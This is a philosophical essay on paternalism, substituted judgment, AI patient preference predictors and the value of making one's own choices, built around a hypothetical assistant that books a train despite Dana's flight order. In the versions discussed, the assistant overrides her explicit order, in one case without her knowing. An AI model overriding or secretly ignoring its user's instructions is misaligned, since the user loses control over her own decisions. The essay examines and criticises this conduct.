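Substituted judgment sounds like Shiffrin's "substituting judgment", but the two are nearly opposites. Someone who substitutes her judgment in Shiffrin's sense puts her own view in place of another person's, while a surrogate who uses substituted judgment tries to keep her own view out of the decision. Suppose a woman thinks her unconscious father should go on a ventilator but is sure he would have refused. If she refuses on his behalf, she is using substituted judgment. If she agrees to the ventilator because she thinks she knows better, she is much closer to doing what Shiffrin describes.

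*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. Better predictions can help answer the question, but they cannot show that the moral claim is true.

Supported decision-making is an alternative for people who can take part in a decision but find it difficult. In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, Barclay (2024) explains that a supporter might simplify complicated information, go through the options or help the person put her decision into words. The decision is then hers, and others should treat it as structurally decisive, in Groll's term. A surrogate makes the decision himself, even if he does exactly what the person wants, as Carl's surrogate does. Under a 2019 law in the Australian state of Victoria, surrogates must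 act on a person's will and preferences unless this would cause her serious harm. Barclay still classes this as surrogate decision-making, because someone else decides whether to follow her wishes.

Many disability advocates want support in making decisions to replace surrogates almost entirely. Barclay argues, however, that for some people with severe or profound cognitive disabilities, having a surrogate decide can express more respect than treating them as the decision-maker. A patient in a coma can't decide even with support, so somebody else has to decide for her.

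### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgment depends on surrogates knowing what patients would want, and they often don't. Researchers usually test this by asking competent people which treatments they would choose in hypothetical medical situations, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed the existing studies and found that surrogates were wrong in about a third of cases. A coin toss between accepting and refusing a treatment would be wrong half the time. Predictions matter most when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, and in those cases relatives' guesses are only slightly better than chance, according to Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*.

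Decades of effort have not persuaded most people to write an advance directive, and those who do may not foresee the situation they end up in. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found no evidence that such planning affects end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

### Predicting from statistics, or from a patient's own words

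Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about the treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would most likely want.

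Earp and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She never wrote an advance directive, and her husband and her parents are sharply divided over what her wishes would be. A predictor based on surveys might find that most young women with her background would not want treatment to continue. But S could be an exception, and her age and education would not reveal that.

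Earp and colleagues' alternative is the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. Engineers would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as her emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The result would be a "digital psychological twin" that relatives and doctors could consult. It would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to reach the decision, including how much say her family should have. Earp and colleagues want people to give permission in advance where possible, and they intend the P4 mainly to help human surrogates, not to replace them.

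### What the tests have found

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a full prototype, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues, used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

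In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from those of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy was 53 per cent after five choices and 64 per cent after ten, and then improved little. It did better when the two treatments were clearly different, but a relative would need the least help with those choices.

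GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may well do better. A more basic problem is that 70 per cent accuracy may be little evidence that a program can predict individual choices. If 70 per cent of people want resuscitation, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 70 per cent of the time without using any information about the patient. It would be wrong about every patient who wants to refuse, and those are the patients a personalized predictor is supposed to serve. Cheng and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, say it is still unclear whether language models can predict individual choices when patients differ in what they want.

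Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study outside medicine, in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the transcripts to simulate them. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. It would be, but the study's figure compares the simulations with people's own consistency and is not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeat their own answers 80 per cent of the time, for example, a simulation that does 85 per cent as well is right 68 per cent of the time, about as often as a relative is.

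The same calculation shows that nobody should expect perfect predictions. People who give different answers two weeks apart may not have a settled preference to predict.

### Whether a correct forecast respects the patient

Defenders of the P4 argue that it would help others carry out the patient's own values. If S's husband and parents want to decide as she would have decided, a more accurate prediction would help them. Without one, they may follow their own hopes and fears but present the decision as hers.

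Critics reply that respect for autonomy takes more than a correct answer. Some object to predictions from demographic data because S's age and religion are not her reasons for wanting anything. A P4 trained on her own writing partly meets this objection, but Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, deny that such a digital twin would respect her autonomy. In their view, it also matters how others reach the decision and what kind of agent makes it. A language model can't understand the reasoning behind her preferences as someone who has shared her life can. (They don't object to all prediction, since they went on to help build the Swiss models.)

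Earp and colleagues answer that we don't ask this much of relatives. Suppose a grandfather has said he would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery. His family can respect that without knowing why he feels that way. This is a good reply to the demand for understanding, but the family is passing on a wish the grandfather expressed. A P4 might infer a wish from emails about other things, and the patient may never have considered the question or made a decision that could be passed on.

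Groll, in *Medicine and Well-Being*, offers a way to accept what is right on both sides. He separates autonomy, which includes a competent patient's right to decide about her own care, from authenticity, which is living by her own values. An advance directive is a decision, so following it respects her autonomy. Substituted judgment serves authenticity, which Groll regards as part of a person's well-being, so it is a more personal way of acting in the patient's best interests. On this view, an accurate P4 could benefit S greatly by making her treatment more likely to fit her values, but neither the P4 nor a well-informed husband would be exercising her right to decide.

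*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises a practical objection. If there is good evidence of what the patient wanted, surrogates can use it directly, and if there isn't, a language model trained on the patient's social media posts has little to go on. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an old email in which a patient called John said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. Such a P4 could be useful, because people might not have found the email without it. But once the family has read the email, they can rely on John's words, and the P4 has worked mainly as a search engine. Its prediction would matter more if the evidence were hundreds of small hints that no relative could add up, but that is also when the family would find the prediction hardest to check.

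### Predicting her choice, or correcting it

A P4 could predict what the patient would actually choose, or what would fit her deeper values. Earp and colleagues favour the second. They think a morbid fear of needles that would have made her refuse a drip should not by itself stop doctors from giving her one now that she is unconscious. They also want to set aside weakness of will and passing emotions. This makes substituted judgment very similar to acting on idealized preferences.

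Under this change, doctors may give the patient the drip once she is unconscious, based on what she would have wanted. This is odd because, while she was competent, she could have refused it out of fear, and they would have had to accept her refusal. Earp and colleagues could reply that the fear no longer distresses her, so there is less reason to let it determine her treatment. That is a sensible argument about what is good for her, but giving her the drip is harder to describe as respect for the decision she would have made, because she would have said no.

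It also makes the tests harder to interpret. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing predictions with what people say they would choose. If a P4 predicts that someone would accept a drip and she says she would refuse, that counts as an error, although accepting it might fit her deeper values. Researchers couldn't tell a successful correction of her stated choice from a mistake without an independent way to identify those values.

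Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if a P4 were as accurate as its supporters hope, surrogates and doctors might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it. They could then find it hard to choose what they believed was best for the patient. Earp and colleagues want human surrogates to remain responsible for the decision, and would let families ignore the P4 unless the patient had wanted them to use it.

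Patients may also care who decides, as well as which treatment they get. Someone might prefer her sister's guess to a computer's better one. According to research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. For the rest, accuracy or sparing their families the burden may matter more. The best protection for both groups is to ask them, while they are well, how they want decisions made for them. A patient who has agreed to a P4 has decided how others should decide for her, much as Dana does in version D.

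### When the person could be asked

The main argument for a P4 is that the patient cannot speak and the alternatives are poor. Software that is right 70 per cent of the time may be better than a relative who is right two-thirds of the time. But Dana can speak, and there is a good alternative, which is to send her a message. Her answer might be unwise, but it is far better evidence of what she has decided than any forecast, because she makes the decision by answering.

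The doctor's position changes in the same way when a patient wakes up. Until then, he may have good reason to act on a prediction of what she would want. Once she can understand the options, he has to explain them and accept her answer, however reliable the prediction was. If he still treats her based on the prediction, he is substituting his judgment for hers, in Shiffrin's sense, on a matter that is hers to decide. This is no longer substituted judgment, because she can decide for herself. Dana's assistant is in this position both in version A, where Dana has answered, and in version B, where nobody has asked her.

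Asking a patient what she wants also gives her a reason to think about her situation, and she may change her mind as she does. If a program predicted her revised preference and acted on it, she would not do that thinking, and nobody could check whether the program was right. These problems remain even if, as a defender of prediction could argue, first answers are unreliable because people revise them, and a good model would predict the revised ones.

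The software can still help people who are able to decide for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version that researchers at the National University of Singapore are developing as a "patient co-pilot". It takes a patient through a series of scenarios, learns how she weighs things like comfort, independence and a longer life, and helps her apply those priorities to a complicated medical choice. Earp and colleagues also welcome the suggestion that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive for the patient to correct while she is still well. In both cases she sees the prediction and can reject it before anyone acts on it, so it supports her decision.

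## What is lost if the outcome is the one the person would have chosen

Suppose the noon train suits Dana perfectly. She sleeps well, arrives rested and is pleased that her assistant booked it. She also could have switched back to the flight for free. If she still has a complaint, it must be that making the choice herself had value to her, whichever ticket she ended up with.

### Three reasons to want a choice

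In his 1986 lectures *The Significance of Choice*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it. He starts with a restaurant menu, where the obvious reason to order for yourself is that you will probably get something you like. Scanlon calls this the predictive or instrumental value of choice, and it varies with the circumstances. A diner who is drunk or knows nothing about the cuisine may eat better if a friend orders.

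A choice has demonstrative value when it expresses something about the person who makes it. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself because he wants it to reflect his feelings about her, even though she would be more likely to like it if she chose it. He also wants to write his own lectures, even if a talented graduate student could write better ones.

The symbolic value of making a choice depends on whether people normally make it for themselves. If adults usually make a certain kind of choice unless they are incompetent, someone who doesn't get to make it may seem incompetent. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, even if he would enjoy it less, to avoid admitting in public how little he knows about food.

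Since we are supposing that the prediction is correct, choosing has no predictive value for Dana. In version A, where she orders the flight, her own choice would have given her a worse journey. The demonstrative value of choosing is small for most journeys, but not for all. Suppose she is travelling to her father's birthday and he used to drive trains. If the assistant books the train because she would eventually have thought of this, she gets the right ticket but can't say that the idea was hers. There is some evidence that people notice such losses. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) cites research in which people felt less ownership of text they had published when an AI had written it for them.

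The symbolic loss may shrink as more people use assistants. If most travellers let software pick their trains, nobody will think less of Dana for doing the same. But people will presumably still expect an assistant to follow a clear order, so version A could make her look less competent than other people even when version B no longer does.

Scanlon thinks that laws restricting people's freedom for their own good are likely to seem justified when the choice risks a very serious loss, people are badly placed to avoid that loss by choosing, the choice has little demonstrative value, and the mistake is so common that the law treats no particular group as inferior. An assistant that blocks nothing may need less justification than a law, but a few hours of lost sleep is not a very serious loss.

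### Living by one's values and having the last word

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. A person has non-alienation in a matter to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine it, and she has sovereignty if she has the last word about it.

A person can have the last word over his life without living by his commitments, and the reverse. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), Enoch imagines that he is committed to a diet, for the sake of his health and the people he loves, but gives in to a dessert. He has the last word but acts against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he no longer has the last word.

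Dana's assistant in version A resembles the son, except that Dana can get the flight back, so her position is closer to another of Enoch's examples. He imagines that he keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by the bacon in a cafeteria, so the owner places it away from eye level. He can still take the bacon, and leaving it fits his commitments, so he seems to have both sovereignty and non-alienation. Enoch thinks something is still missing, because he leaves the bacon largely thanks to the owner. He compares this to an archer who shoots well but hits the bullseye by a fluke. In a fully autonomous choice, a person lives by her commitments because the choice was hers.

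This describes Dana's loss in version C well, because she would have got the train whatever she ordered, so even a good choice on her part doesn't explain the booking. In version B, her values do help to explain it, but only because the assistant modelled them, not because she acted on them.

Enoch does not say that every such loss is wrong. Autonomy comes in degrees, and he thinks it would be "objectionably fetishistic" for an archer to accept a lower chance of hitting the bullseye just to make it likelier that any hit was due to skill. By the same reasoning, it would be odd for Dana to accept worse journeys just so she could say she had chosen them. Enoch reports that the philosopher Mikhail Valdman goes further and denies that anything like sovereignty is valuable. If Valdman is right, Dana has lost nothing in any of the four versions.

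### Judgment that goes unused

One train ticket won't affect Dana's ability to make decisions, but an assistant that arranges everything might. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) discuss an assistant that reads its user's calendar and email and tells her when to leave for her next meeting. She no longer has to look up the address or plan the route, but doing so would keep her involved in how her messages, appointments and surroundings fit together. Schiller and colleagues argue that an assistant could change how a person relates to her own life even if it only did things she might have done herself.

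Their argument is philosophical, and there is little evidence on whether judgment declines. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study in which office workers and other professionals who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But people can put in less effort without losing an ability, and losing some abilities matters little. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers someone only if that person needs it to see their situation accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on that judgment.

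Deciding how much rest matters compared with adventure is not a practical skill like reading timetables or navigating by the stars. If the assistant made all of Dana's travel choices for years, she would settle such priorities less often, and the assistant would have less new evidence about them. It would also become less clear what it means for the assistant's prediction to be correct, because she might no longer have a settled view for it to match.

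### The case that the loss is trivial

Scanlon himself would probably not worry much about the train. He regards losing the freedom to ride without a seat belt as trivial, although he recognizes that some people resent even a brief warning buzzer. People give up more than this for convenience every day, for example by taking the set menu or letting a partner plan the holiday.

Delegating can also be an exercise of autonomy. Scanlon observes that people can value being able to choose whether to have a choice. If Dana hands over her travel bookings so that she has time to write a novel, she arguably has more control over her life than someone who spends her evenings comparing fares.

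One reply is that a free choice can lead to a life with little autonomy. Enoch mentions a person who chooses, with full responsibility, to join a cult and follow its leader's detailed rules. Delegating train bookings gives up far less autonomy, so this reply matters only if the assistant takes over a great many of the person's decisions.

A better reply is that the argument covers only choices Dana has delegated. It applies to version D, where she asked the assistant to decide, and perhaps to version B, if she has tacitly permitted such bookings. It doesn't apply to version A, where she made the choice herself. If choosing matters little to her, she has a good reason to give it up for little in return, but that doesn't entitle the assistant to give it up for her. A colleague who swaps her sandwich for one she will like better does her very little harm, but she can still object because the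 sandwich was hers.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have measured how much people value making a decision themselves, beyond what they expect to gain from it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment in which participants could make a decision that affected their earnings or hand it to another participant. Each stated the minimum effort she would require from the other person before handing it over. At that minimum, keeping the decision and giving it up should have been equally attractive to her. Each option also amounted to a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Bartling and colleagues later offered her the same two gambles with no decision attached, and asked what sure sum she would accept in place of each. On average, participants valued the gamble from giving up the decision about 17 per cent more highly, so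 they had demanded a better gamble as compensation for losing the decision.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had people bet either on their own ability to answer a quiz question or on a partner's. Going by their own estimates of the chances, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. Overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, because the 56.4 per cent figure is based on those estimates. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control.

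In both experiments the decision could still affect what people earned, whereas in Dana's case the outcome is the same whoever chooses. Lübbecke and Schnedler (2019) came closer to testing that case in *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship*. Participants attempted a logic puzzle that looked harder than it was. A second participant, who didn't know whether the answer was right, could pay to replace it with the correct solution. After learning whether their own answers were correct, the first participants decided whether they would pay €0.10 to reject any replacement. Those who had solved the puzzle would earn the same bonus either way, and rejecting the help could not affect the helper's payment.

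About 20 per cent of those who had solved the puzzle paid to keep their own answer. They were willing to pay €2.10 on average, roughly a quarter of the bonus. They do not seem to have been trying to prove their competence, because about 25 per cent rejected the help whether or not the helper would learn that their answer was right. The share fell to about 14 per cent when the helper would not learn that they had rejected the help, but this was still significantly more than the share who paid for a pointless option in a separate check for mistakes. Lübbecke and Schnedler conclude that some people want to have produced the solution themselves, and that some also want the helper to know it.

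The 14 per cent figure is probably the best guide to Dana's case. Lübbecke and Schnedler used a human helper because they thought nobody would want to send a signal to a robot. Even that figure may be too high, since the instructions called the help "interference" and asked participants whether they wanted to "resist" it. Most people accepted the help, which supports the view that the loss is usually small.

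### Advice from an AI, or action by one

Experiments with AI also suggest that people like to stay involved. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value differed between players. An AI "Advisor" suggested moves in one game, a "Coach" commented on the player's own proposals in another, and a "Delegate" made the moves in another. All three used the same language model, which bargained better than people did. Players could decline its help on any turn.

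The Advisor was the favourite of 44 per cent of participants and the Delegate of only 19 per cent, yet groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the Delegate. With the Advisor and the Coach, players often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions and made worse offers. They may not have realized which version would earn them more, so this doesn't show that they knowingly gave up earnings for control. But *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites a meta-analysis that fits their preference. It found that people prefer systems that advise them and favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves results.

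Preferences also depend on the task. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, each of whom rated nine of 45 tasks that an AI might do for them. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health care or professional work, and less willing to hand over a task if they worried it would become less fulfilling. In their written answers, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. Dana's assistant therefore handles a kind of task that people mind delegating relatively little. But someone who wants the final say over a booking probably wants to approve it beforehand rather than reverse it afterwards.

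### When people hand over personal decisions

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions, including those that others take for her, do not fit her values. They examined 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's Claude models, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for the risk of each kind of disempowerment, from none to severe. In a test, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

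One of the risks, "action distortion potential", arises when a user largely hands over actions or decisions that involve her values. The severe form, in which she hands over many of them across different parts of her life, occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages and instructions on when to send them, then appeared to send the messages almost unchanged.

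Since Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't observe what users valued, they also looked for signs that users had acted against their values, such as regret. Some users said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Such signs appeared in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may not return to say so. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

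These figures have little bearing on paternalism, because the users in the romantic example asked for the scripts and Claude supplied them. The danger there was that Claude complied too readily. The definition also covers what Enoch calls non-alienation but not sovereignty. If the train fits Dana's values, the assistant has not disempowered her by this definition, even if it overruled her order.

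### Dislike is not proof of a wrong

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. People can therefore approve of help that may lead them away from their own values. In version C, Dana may be happy with her assistant only because she doesn't know that it ignores her orders.

People can also dislike things that do not wrong them. Many participants in the quiz experiment would have paid to bet on themselves. If Owens and colleagues had assigned every bet to the partner, some participants would have been disappointed but not wronged, because they had no right to choose the rules of the game. Dana, however, does have a claim to decide how she travels, and that claim does not depend on how much people enjoy deciding.

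The experiments are more useful for estimating how much someone loses when another party decides for her, and so how large a benefit would justify doing it. They can also help a company guess what new users would permit, but the guess will be wrong for some of them. Most of Lübbecke and Schnedler's participants accepted help that others paid to refuse, and an assistant cannot tell from the averages which group Dana belongs to.
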